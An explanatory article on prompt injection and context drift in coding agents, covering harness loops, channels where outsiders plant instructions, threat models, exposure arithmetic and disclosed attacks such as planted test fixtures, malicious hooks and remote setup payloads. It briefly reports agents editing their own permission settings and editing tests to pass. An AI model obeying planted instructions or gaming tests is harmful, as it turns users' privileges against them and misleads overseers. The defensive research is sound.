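# Prompt injection and context drift in coding agents that read new material at every step

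## How does a coding agent work, and what is prompt injection?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools. It reads and edits files, runs shell commands and, in most products, fetches web pages. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in a loop, reading the result of each action before choosing the next.

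Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction, although the attacker had no right to give one. Context drift is a separate fault that can also cause an agent to stray from its legitimate instructions. Over a long session, those instructions drop out of the model's input or remain there but lose their effect. Coding agents face both problems because they receive instructions and working material through the same channel, as text that changes with every action.

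### The loop

A language model on its own can only turn text into more text. To open a file, it needs the ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, meaning all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action.

One pass through the loop goes like this. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the loop, or with a tool call: the name of a tool plus its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command to run. The harness checks the call against the permissions in force, runs it and appends the output to the context. Then it sends the whole thing to the model again. In Codex, according to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, each new prompt begins with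 an exact copy of the previous one and adds only the latest material at the end. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step *t* as

C_t = (p, a_1, o_1, …, a_(t−1), o_(t−1))

where p is the prompt, each a is an action and each o is the observation that the action returned. Whatever entered at step 3 is still there at step 30, unless the harness takes it out.

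A step is one pass through this loop. Vendors tend to call it a "turn", but they define the word differently. Anthropic's *Agent loop* counts each pass as a turn, while Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the final answer as one turn, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

The context of a working agent typically holds:

- the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions
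- descriptions of the available tools
- instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a project keeps its conventions and build commands for agents (AGENTS.md is becoming a shared format across products, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes)
- the user's request and any later messages
- the contents of files that the agent has opened
- the output of commands
- web pages and search results
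- summaries of earlier work, including notes from previous sessions.

Harnesses label these pieces. In Codex, each initial item has a role, and the roles rank from "system" through "developer" and "user" down to "assistant". The labels are only a rough guide to authorship. Codex assigns the role "user" both to guidance from instruction files and to requests the user has just typed. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, one message type carries both the user's input and tool results. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) trust the user's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings, and distrust everything that comes from the repository or from command output. They distrust project instruction files because any contributor to the repository can modify them, even though Codex gives the contents of those files the role "user".

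### One harmless task, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a login module. Anthropic uses a similar task as its example in both documents. Before the first step, the context contains Anthropic's system prompt, the tool descriptions, the team's CLAUDE.md and the request. A typical run might then take six steps.

| Step | Tool call | Text that enters | Who wrote it |
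|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test suite | A report of three failures | The makers of the test program, the authors of the tests, and the authors of any code that prints while it runs |
| 2 | Search the repository | Matching lines from several files | Every contributor whose line matches |
| 3 | Read the source file and its test file | The full text of both | The project's contributors, past and present |
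| 4 | Edit the source file | The change and a confirmation | The model wrote the change, the harness the confirmation |
| 5 | Run the tests again | A report that all tests pass | The same people as in step 1, and the model, whose new code now runs |
| 6 | None | A closing message to the user | The model |

The user wrote almost none of this text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a similar repair and gives representative sizes in tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into for a model. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. The user's request adds 45, and the four files that the agent then opens add 6,900. The terminal shows the user only one line for each file, while the model receives the whole file. Some text can reach the model without any line in the terminal, such as the output of a formatting program that runs after each edit.

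Nobody in this run means any harm, and the agent is right to let other people's text influence what it does, because it could not fix the test otherwise. The failure report determines where it searches, and the search results determine which files it opens.

### Compaction, sub-agents and the Model Context Protocol

Real sessions run longer than six steps, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces older parts of the context with a short summary or removes them, which is called compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user started compaction with a command, and the model's summary of the conversation became the new starting point. Codex now compacts automatically past a threshold, and the replacement includes an encrypted item, so the user cannot simply read what was kept. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's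 requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

Whether a rule stays in context after compaction depends on where it was written. Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction. It reloads an instruction file in a subdirectory only when it next reads a file in that subdirectory. A rule that the user typed in the chat remains only if the summary includes it.

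A sub-agent is a second agent that does part of a task for the main agent. It normally starts with a fresh context and returns only a final report. In Anthropic's simulated session, a sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back 420. This saves space in the main agent's context, but it also means the sub-agent gets its assignment from the main agent instead of the user. Some of Claude Code's built-in sub-agents also skip the project's CLAUDE.md to keep their context small.

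The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is the common way to connect an agent to outside tools, such as a database or an issue tracker. A separate program, the MCP server, provides the tools. The harness gives the model the tools' descriptions, forwards the model's calls to the server and adds the results to the context. The server's operator therefore supplies text in both the descriptions and the results. Bolin mentions that a server can change its list of tools during a session.

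### Why data can act as instructions

The term "prompt injection" appeared in a Twitter post in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison came up with it independently and made it widely known that September. Riley Goodside had just shown that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a contrary instruction. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed to SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack.

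SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless web application builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL where the form expects a name can read or destroy the data. Programmers can reliably prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using parameterised queries. The application sends the query with a gap in it and supplies the value separately, so the database never interprets that value as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered separate slots extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of these models.

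The fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection, because it depends on the database engine having a grammar that separates commands from stored values. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model doesn't make this distinction. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Role labels are part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to give text under one label more weight than text under another, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing inside the model enforces it the way a database engine enforces its grammar.

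*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looked for the boundary between roles in models' internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers applied them to text whose style and label disagreed, the classifiers mostly followed the style. The model therefore represents text that sounds like a user much as it represents actual user text, whatever its label. Ye and colleagues argue that current models still resist many injections because they have learned to recognise familiar ones, which is a weaker protection than identifying where a text came from.

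A further difficulty is that a coding agent, unlike a database, needs to follow some of the advice in the data it reads. A database never has to treat a customer's surname as guidance, but an agent has to use error messages, and often a README that explains how to run the tests. A strict rule against acting on data would stop the agent from working. It would instead have to judge each time whether a piece of text helps with the user's task or substitutes a different one.

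David C therefore suggests comparing prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem instead, in which a program that holds privileges is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises developers to limit what a misled model can do. Ye and colleagues' finding perhaps leaves slightly more room to repair the model itself, since developers can at least measure the confusion they want to reduce, but it doesn't provide the kind of boundary between instructions and data that a database has.

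### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who usually tries to override the instructions of an application's developer, as in Goodside's translation example. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the session and leaves text in material that the model will read later. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* by asking what happens if someone other than the user is prompting. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running untrusted code.

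Indirect prompt injection is the main concern for coding agents. The user generally owns the files and credentials at stake and has little reason to attack the agent. An outsider has more reason, because the harness carries out tool calls with the user's privileges. Outsiders can also plant instructions in many places, from source comments to issue trackers.

Whether an instruction is an injection depends on authority, the right of a person or a text to direct the agent or to permit an action, and wording alone does not establish that. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub, gives the example of a project that tells its own issue-sorting agent to skip an issue. The project has the authority to do this, so the instruction is configuration. An outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check has no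 such authority and is attacking it.

### Context drift

The literature has no settled meaning for "context drift". *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gradual divergence of a model's outputs from behaviour consistent with the goal. The paper measures it at each turn *t* as D_t = D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t), where q_t is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens, p_t is that of a reference model that stands in for goal-consistent behaviour, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Elsewhere the paper uses the term for the loss or corruption of relevant information in the context. Either problem could occur without the other, since the first concerns the model's outputs and the second concerns its input.

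Other authors use the phrase differently or study a related fault under another name. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, where old images crowd out what the task depends on and important progress, such as unsaved work, never appears on the screen. Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, treats inconsistent output from an agent as a likely sign that a project document is missing or out of date. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Treude and Baltes call a similar problem "context rot" and found stale code references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Liu and colleagues study staleness within a session. In their example, an agent reads that free shipping starts at 100, someone lowers the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view, and the agent then denies free shipping to an order of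 60. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracks "persona drift", in which an agent departs from its initial assistant manner over a long coding session.

A narrower definition of context drift is useful for understanding who directs a coding agent. In this sense, drift is when the instructions in the context, and how much they influence the agent, change during a session. Drift weakens an instruction that has authority, which distinguishes it from prompt injection, where someone adds an instruction without authority.

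Suppose the user in the failing-test example told the agent at the start to leave the test file alone, but many steps later the agent edits it anyway. Text that an outsider left in the repository may have led it to do so. Or nobody interfered, but compaction dropped the user's rule, and changing the test was the quickest way to make it pass. The edit could look the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. Filtering out hostile text would not restore the missing rule, and restating the rule would leave the outsider's text in the context, where the model would read it again at the next step.

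## Who can place instructions in front of a coding agent, and where?

An instruction is an injection only if its author had no right to give it, so judging the risk to a coding agent starts with identifying who can write the text it reads. In a threat model, security researchers specify what an attacker can write to, what the attacker knows and wants, and what they assume is out of the attacker's reach.

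### The attacker

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, rank attackers by what they can write to. The least powerful can post issues (bug reports and requests), put comments in code and publish web pages, but they cannot access private repositories. More capable attackers can also publish add-ons for agents, such as MCP servers, sometimes through an official marketplace. The most capable can interfere with network traffic as well. Even the least powerful attackers are a serious concern, because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project.

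Attackers vary in how much they know about their target. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) assumes that an outsider knows the type of application but not the exact system prompt. Attackers on open-source projects can often learn more, because the project's agent configuration file is public. In Nakibly and Babo's study of hidden text on GitHub, 9 of 43 attacks named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which appear only in such files.

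An attacker may succeed without knowing anything about the user. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants, not coding agents, against a provider who could write only the text about its own product. The provider's text gave general directions, and the assistant filled in the user's needs and preferences from information it was allowed to see. A coding agent can probably do the same, since it can search the user's files.

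Maloyan and Namiot list five aims an attacker may have: stealing data, inserting harmful code, gaining privileges, disrupting work and securing lasting access. The attacks that Nakibly and Babo found fall into three groups. Most often, the attacker wanted secrets the agent could reach, such as access tokens. Others tried to get the agent to do unrelated work for them, from promoting their repositories to adding a backdoor to a program. The rest tried to falsify the agent's verdict, for instance by getting it to report that an issue had passed review. Running commands on the machine is often a step toward one of these aims.

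A forged verdict is dangerous when other software acts on it. Some projects let their agents coordinate through short markers in public comments, and a few of these markers record an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can post the same markers. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real markers, and they did not examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who posted them.

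Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker cannot change the system prompt, intercept messages between the user and the agent, or touch the user's machine except through the agent. Bouras and colleagues assume that the harness and its stored permissions are also out of the attacker's reach. These assumptions can fail if the agent itself can change the things the attacker supposedly can't reach. For example, GitHub Copilot could edit the settings file that controlled its own confirmation prompts until Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025.

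### The channels

The table lists the main ways other people's text can reach a coding agent. "On demand" means the text enters only when the agent opens, searches or fetches something.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When it enters the context | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| README file | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | On demand | Visitors' agents, and the project's own |
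| Instruction file | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Automatically | The agent of anyone who works in the repository |
| Skill file | Its publisher, or the project's contributors if it is in the repository | Name and description first, the rest on demand | The agent of anyone who installs it or works in the repository |
| Source comment | Anyone whose code the project has accepted | On demand | Any agent that works on the code |
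| Command output | The authors of the programs that run and of the data they print | Whenever a command runs | The agent that ran the command |
| Issue, pull request or comment | On a public project, anyone with an account | Automatically if its arrival starts the agent, otherwise on demand | Mainly the maintainers' agents |
| Tool description | The operator of the MCP server | Automatically, before the agent uses the tool | The agent of anyone who connects to the server |
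| Tool result | The operator, and the authors of any records the tool returns | Whenever the agent calls the tool | The agent that called the tool |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | On demand | Any agent that fetches it |
| Dependency | The package's authors, and the authors of packages it relies on | Through its files, or through output when its code runs | The agents of projects that install it |

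**README files and source comments** reach the agent as ordinary project material. A person reviewing a code change may pay little attention to a comment because it has no effect when the program runs, but a language model processes it like any other text.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an instruction file, either AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. The agent loads the file at the start of a session, and its text stays in the prompt throughout the loop, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). At launch, Claude Code reads the instruction files in the working directory and every directory above it. It reads those in subdirectories only when needed.

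**Skill files.** A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, often with scripts. The agent sees its name and description first and reads the rest when needed (*PhantomSkill*, 2026). Users can get skills from public registries, which *MalSkills* (2026) compares to those for MCP servers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likens a skill to a package from npm, the JavaScript registry, because both are third-party software that a developer installs to save work. A malicious publisher can put instructions in the description, the main file, the scripts or the reference documents (*From Instructions to Exploits*, 2026), so a user who checks only the main file may miss them.

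**Command output and dependencies.** The user chooses the command but usually doesn't know everyone whose text it may print. In Bouras and colleagues' example, a contributor or a compromised dependency plants a test fixture, the prepared material that a test runs on. The agent runs the tests only to get the results, but the fixture also prints a false notice with a request to change a security key in the source code. A rule against dangerous commands would not catch the change, because it is an edit to an ordinary source file. The agent can also read a dependency's documentation and source files, so a dependency is more a source of text for several channels than a channel of its own.

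**Issues and pull requests.** A pull request is a proposed code change with a description by its author. Many projects now run triage agents, which label and sort new issues, or agents that review pull requests. These agents may start work as soon as the text arrives, before a maintainer has read it. They also usually receive the raw text, including HTML comments that GitHub doesn't display.

**Tool descriptions and results.** A tool's description can influence the model before the agent uses the tool, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out, so asking the user to approve each tool call comes too late to prevent it. A server can also attach hints to its tools, such as that a tool only reads data. According to the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), software that connects to a server must treat these hints as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Even a trusted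 server can return hostile content in its results. For example, a server that fetches GitHub issues will also return issues that contain malicious instructions.

An attacker can publish a web page that search engines will find or alter online documentation that developers already consult. The user may have asked only for help with an error and may never see which pages the agent read.

### README files and issues work in opposite directions

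Maintainers write a README largely for people outside the project, whose agents also read it, for instance when a developer asks an agent to add the library to a program. Issues come from outside the project, and the maintainers' own agents read them. Nakibly and Babo point out that the likely victim of a hostile README is therefore a visitor to the project, while the likely victim of a hostile issue is the project itself. A README attack usually requires a maintainer who is willing to attack the project's own users, but a stranger can file a hostile issue. Nakibly and Babo found far fewer attacks in READMEs than in issues.

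The rule has exceptions. One account posted bait issues in its own repositories to attack the agents of outsiders who offered to do the work. Pull requests also carry text in both directions between maintainers and contributors. Maintainers often supply a template, which a contributor's agent reads while filling it in, and the maintainers' review agent then reads the result. GitHub copies the template into each new pull request, so the project wrote some of the text that appears under a contributor's name.

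Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack when it is meant to turn someone else's agent against the people it works for, no matter who wrote it. Someone who plants a hostile instruction in their own repository to test their own agent is therefore not attacking anyone. This definition works better than a list of trusted authors, because a project's lead developer can be trustworthy to the team and still attack visitors. However, applying it requires judging the other party's interests, which software can't easily do from the text alone.

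### The confused deputy

An outsider who steers an agent uses privileges that someone else legitimately holds. This is the confused-deputy problem, which David C compares to prompt injection. The name comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

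Hardy argues that the code for writing the debugging output was correct. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but could not specify which one to use. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file wasn't the only one that needed protection. Tymshare's engineers added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, a user without permission to write to the billing file could have given the compiler only the file's name, which would not have been enough to make the compiler write there.

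A coding agent's harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files to access and which commands to run. This is why Bouras and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem. For example, an agent that sorts issues may have a shell and a token that can write to the repository. Someone who is only allowed to post an issue can then try to get the agent to use that token for them.

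The problem is probably harder for coding agents than it was for Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user ran the compiler and supplied a file name in the expected place, so the engineers knew exactly where outside influence came in. An agent's choice of file can depend on anything in its context, including text written by people who have never used the agent.

### Maloyan and Namiot's taxonomy

Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and classified attacks along three dimensions:

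- **Delivery** is the route to the agent. Text can come directly through the user's input, indirectly through a repository, documentation or the web, or through a protocol, which covers both MCP and network traffic.
- **Form** is how the attack works on the model: through wording, through the meaning of text or code, or through images, audio and video.
- **Spread** is what happens afterwards. An attack can act once, persist in settings or memory, or pass itself on through pull requests, packages or other agents.

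An attack can be classified on each dimension and may fall into several categories at once. For example, a poisoned tool description is delivered through a protocol and usually works through its meaning. Maloyan and Namiot intend the scheme to describe the parts of an attack, so overlaps are not necessarily a flaw.

Some channels in the table fit the delivery dimension easily. Web pages have their own category, READMEs come under documentation, and tool descriptions come under MCP. Command output has no category, although Maloyan and Namiot's threat model requires agents to treat tool responses as untrusted data. Skill files have no category either, although Maloyan and Namiot discuss attacks on skills at length. Dependencies are split between spread and documentation, which includes the files that list a project's packages. Direct injection has a category but no clear attacker, because none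 of the three levels in the threat model describes a hostile user.

The repository category causes more trouble because it groups instruction files with issues. A stranger can open an issue without approval, but normally needs a maintainer to accept a change to an instruction file. Once accepted, the change loads in every session, while an issue reaches only agents that process it. A team deciding which text to keep away from its agent needs to treat the two differently, but the category doesn't distinguish them.

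The categories of form are also hard to separate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person with a plausible story. Such an attack depends on both its wording and its meaning. Maloyan and Namiot also include code that looks safe but triggers harmful behaviour, which need not contain any instruction to the agent.

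The most useful addition to the list of channels is how instructions spread from one channel to another. A web page normally enters the context once, but if it causes the agent to change its settings or write to its memory, the effect can return in later sessions from a source the user considers their own. The table would not show that connection because it treats each channel separately.

Other researchers classify attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis group them by how the attacker constructs the text rather than how it is delivered, since an attacker can move the same construction to another channel. They regard a poisoned MCP description as a familiar kind of attack in a new place, whereas Maloyan and Namiot give protocol attacks a main category. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that a designer can't tell from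 the type of attack which component to protect, and instead sorts threats by seven layers of the system and by how long they take to appear. All three schemes help to describe an attack, but none is organised around who could have written the text, which determines whether the author had authority.

### Instruction files are meant to be obeyed

An agent can treat what arrives through most of the channels as information rather than instructions. Damianakis and Psounis summarise vendors' documents in a ranking that gives medium authority to the user's message and none to tool outputs, web pages and MCP tool descriptions. The ranking omits project instruction files. These files exist to direct the agent, so giving them no authority would defeat their purpose, but contributors can change them.

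Vendors give instruction files considerable weight. Claude Code introduces them with an instruction to follow them exactly and a statement that they override default behaviour (Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). A version of Codex's system prompt reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes AGENTS.md as a way for people to give the agent instructions or tips, and ranks it below the user's direct instructions.

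Xu and Wu tested how much this weight matters when nobody is attacking. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

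Xu and Wu argue that the project file has this influence because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. To test this, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file telling the agent to follow the code when the code and the documentation disagreed. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The project file had not changed, so its influence depended heavily on whether another instruction settled the conflict.

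The training that Xu and Wu describe is meant to protect agents from hostile text in web pages and command output. It offers less protection against someone who can edit the instruction file, because text there ranks higher. The experiment shows that an agent can notice a problem with the file and still follow it. None of the files asked for anything suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would follow a harmful request there as readily as an outdated convention.

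Bouras and colleagues distrust project instruction files. They let the model read the files and follow their conventions, but the files cannot add permissions. Anthropic's restriction is narrower. Claude Code loads a project's CLAUDE.md but asks for approval the first time such a file imports text from outside the working directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval request protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Files in the user's personal configuration normally don't need this approval, because the user wrote them.

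An instruction file has limited authority even if only honest maintainers have edited it. Maintainers can reasonably tell any agent how to format code for their project, but they have no comparable right to decide what a visitor's agent does with the visitor's passwords or other projects. Nakibly and Babo found one project with hidden instructions for agents to add a promotional header to files they created, even outside that project's repository. They classified this as steering what an agent writes, not as an attack, though a developer who found the header in unrelated work might consider it one.

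## What changes when an agent reads new material before every action?

An agent that reads new material before every action gives an attacker more opportunities than a chatbot that summarises one web page. In the failing-test example, the agent read other people's text at four of its six steps, and a longer task can take hundreds of tool calls. Repeated reading also causes problems that a single reading would not. Text stays in the context after the agent has read it, a file can change between the agent's check and its use, and a stranger's words can come to look like the user's.

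### Exposure adds up

Suppose an agent encounters hostile text n times, and each encounter has the same probability p of redirecting it. The agent resists a single encounter with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, it resists all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

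For p = 0.1% and n = 500, (0.999)^500 is about 0.61, so P is about 39%. P passes 50% at 693 encounters. If p is 0.01%, P is about 5% after 500 encounters.

Measured values of p vary a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded. At 0.5%, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success after 100 encounters, and at 8.5% the chance passes 40% after six. Participants could see the whole conversation, which an outsider normally can't, so ordinary attacks probably succeed less often.

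The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts succeed independently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results that can be used to check this. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% succeeded. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Against the older Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in all 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 23.

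The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. In an extreme case, an attack would always work in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average p would be 10%, and the formula would give 65% after ten attempts, but the real chance of success in a randomly chosen scenario would still be 10%, however often the attacker tried.

Concentration makes successful attacks happen together but does not reduce their average number. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models also succeeded against other models at rates of 44% to 81%. Thousands of similar agents may well respond to a planted text in the same way, so it may fail against all of them or affect many users on the same day.

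Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. In a long-horizon attack, the attacker spreads the goal over several steps so that no single tool result looks hostile. *ROPE* (2026) tested such attacks on simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks. Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 71.0% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% against Qwen3-235B and 28.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are older models and none of the tasks involved coding. Still, each piece of text might do nothing on its own, so the formula, which uses separate success rates, would miss the combined effect.

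Two further corrections pull in opposite directions. The first is that n counts encounters with hostile text, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. If an agent reads 500 items and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being hostile, the same p of 0.1% gives a total risk of about 0.05% instead of 39%. (The one-in-1,000 figure is only for illustration.)

The second correction is that attackers choose where to place hostile text. Someone who wants a particular project's secrets can post an issue that its triage agent is certain to read, and tailor the text to the project's public configuration. This increases both the number of hostile encounters and the chance that each one succeeds. An average over all users would therefore overstate the risk to a developer working on private code and understate it for the maintainers of a popular public project. Anthropic notes, however, that real attackers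 usually don't know the deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The value of p may also change during a session. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed hostile text in the result of one tool call per run, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when the text came with the first tool call, in 4 when it came with the second and in 2 when it came with the third. It never succeeded at the fourth or fifth. The samples are small, and some of the later runs may have ended before the agent reached the text, since the paper describes only the first three positions as within the sequence of calls. With a different probability at each encounter, the formula becomes

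P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

which still assumes independence. One possible reason for the pattern is that text the agent reads early has more of the session left in which to influence it.

### Text stays after the agent has read it

Because the harness sends the whole context again at every step, the model in a 30-step session receives the result of step 3 in each of the 27 steps that follow. The text and the model are the same each time, so these are not 27 independent chances for an attack, but the material around the text and the actions available to the agent change. A false statement about how to deploy a program has little effect while the agent is reading source files, but it may matter twenty steps later, when the agent starts the deployment. A filter that examines text only on arrival has to judge it before anyone knows what the agent will be doing when the text becomes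 relevant.

Compaction can remove hostile text or preserve it in another form. The model writes the compaction summary from a context that includes the hostile text, and it may treat a false claim about the project's requirements as an important finding. A malicious sentence in the main CLAUDE.md comes back word for word when Claude Code rereads the file, while one from a web page, like a rule typed in the chat, remains only if the summary repeats it.

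Text may also outlast the session if the agent copies it into a memory file that the harness loads next time. Attackers can also persist across sessions without relying on the model's memory. Datadog Security Labs describes three malicious npm packages that installed start-up hooks for Claude Code. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session, and these ran whenever a developer reopened the affected project. Starting a new conversation would not have stopped them, because they were outside the conversation.

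Other software can also store the malicious text. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack through a web firewall's log. The firewall blocked a malicious request and logged its contents. When someone later asked an agent to review the blocked traffic, the agent acted on the logged text. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code. That figure comes from a short round-up and is weaker evidence than a full experiment, but the attack is plausible because firewall logs store text sent by outsiders.

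### What the agent checked may not be what it uses

Time of check to time of use (TOCTOU) is a long-known software flaw in which a program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. For example, a program may check that a user has permission to write to a file, then open the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file between the two operations, the program writes somewhere the user had no right to change. The usual remedies are to lock the file or to combine the check and the use into one operation that nothing can interrupt.

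Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied this idea to language-model agents in *Mind the Gap*. An agent reads a file or a calendar in one tool call and uses a later call to act on what it read. Other people and programs can change the file or calendar between the two calls. The change can be accidental, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the agent that quotes an outdated free-shipping threshold. An attacker can also show the agent something harmless and replace it before the agent acts.

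Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 simulated tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment that covers banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56, an early call read information and a later call depended on that information being unchanged.

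They tried three countermeasures with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting** changed the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between check and use. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring** used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, then watched for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself.
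- **Tool fusing** joined two calls into one. In the messaging tasks, the average gap between them fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in use, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because on 66 tasks it means a drop from about eight vulnerable runs to about five. The starting figure is also far below the 55 vulnerable plans that the researchers found by hand, perhaps because it includes only what the monitor detected.

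The study shows that agents' plans often contain this kind of gap, but not how often attackers could exploit one, since nobody attacked the agents. Fusing is also a limited remedy, because it saves time by removing the model's chance to interpret the first result before the second call, and a coding agent usually reads a file to decide what to do next. The gap may also be longer for coding agents, particularly if the harness asks for approval and the user takes several minutes to answer.

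*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers on this flaw in agents. One was *Mind the Gap*. The other found the same problem in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change after the agent has planned its action. Two public disclosures from 2026 involve coding agents directly.

The first came in June from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated an attack through a repository whose files all looked ordinary. When they asked Claude Code to get the project running, it followed the project's setup instructions, and the setup process fetched harmful content from outside the repository and ran it. This gave the attacker the developer's own privileges on the machine and access to any passwords and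 keys the developer could reach.

The agent had read the repository but never saw the harmful content, which was stored elsewhere. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) points out that code reviewers and scanners would also have had little to flag. The attacker could replace the outside content at any time without changing the repository, so reviewing the files again would not have helped.

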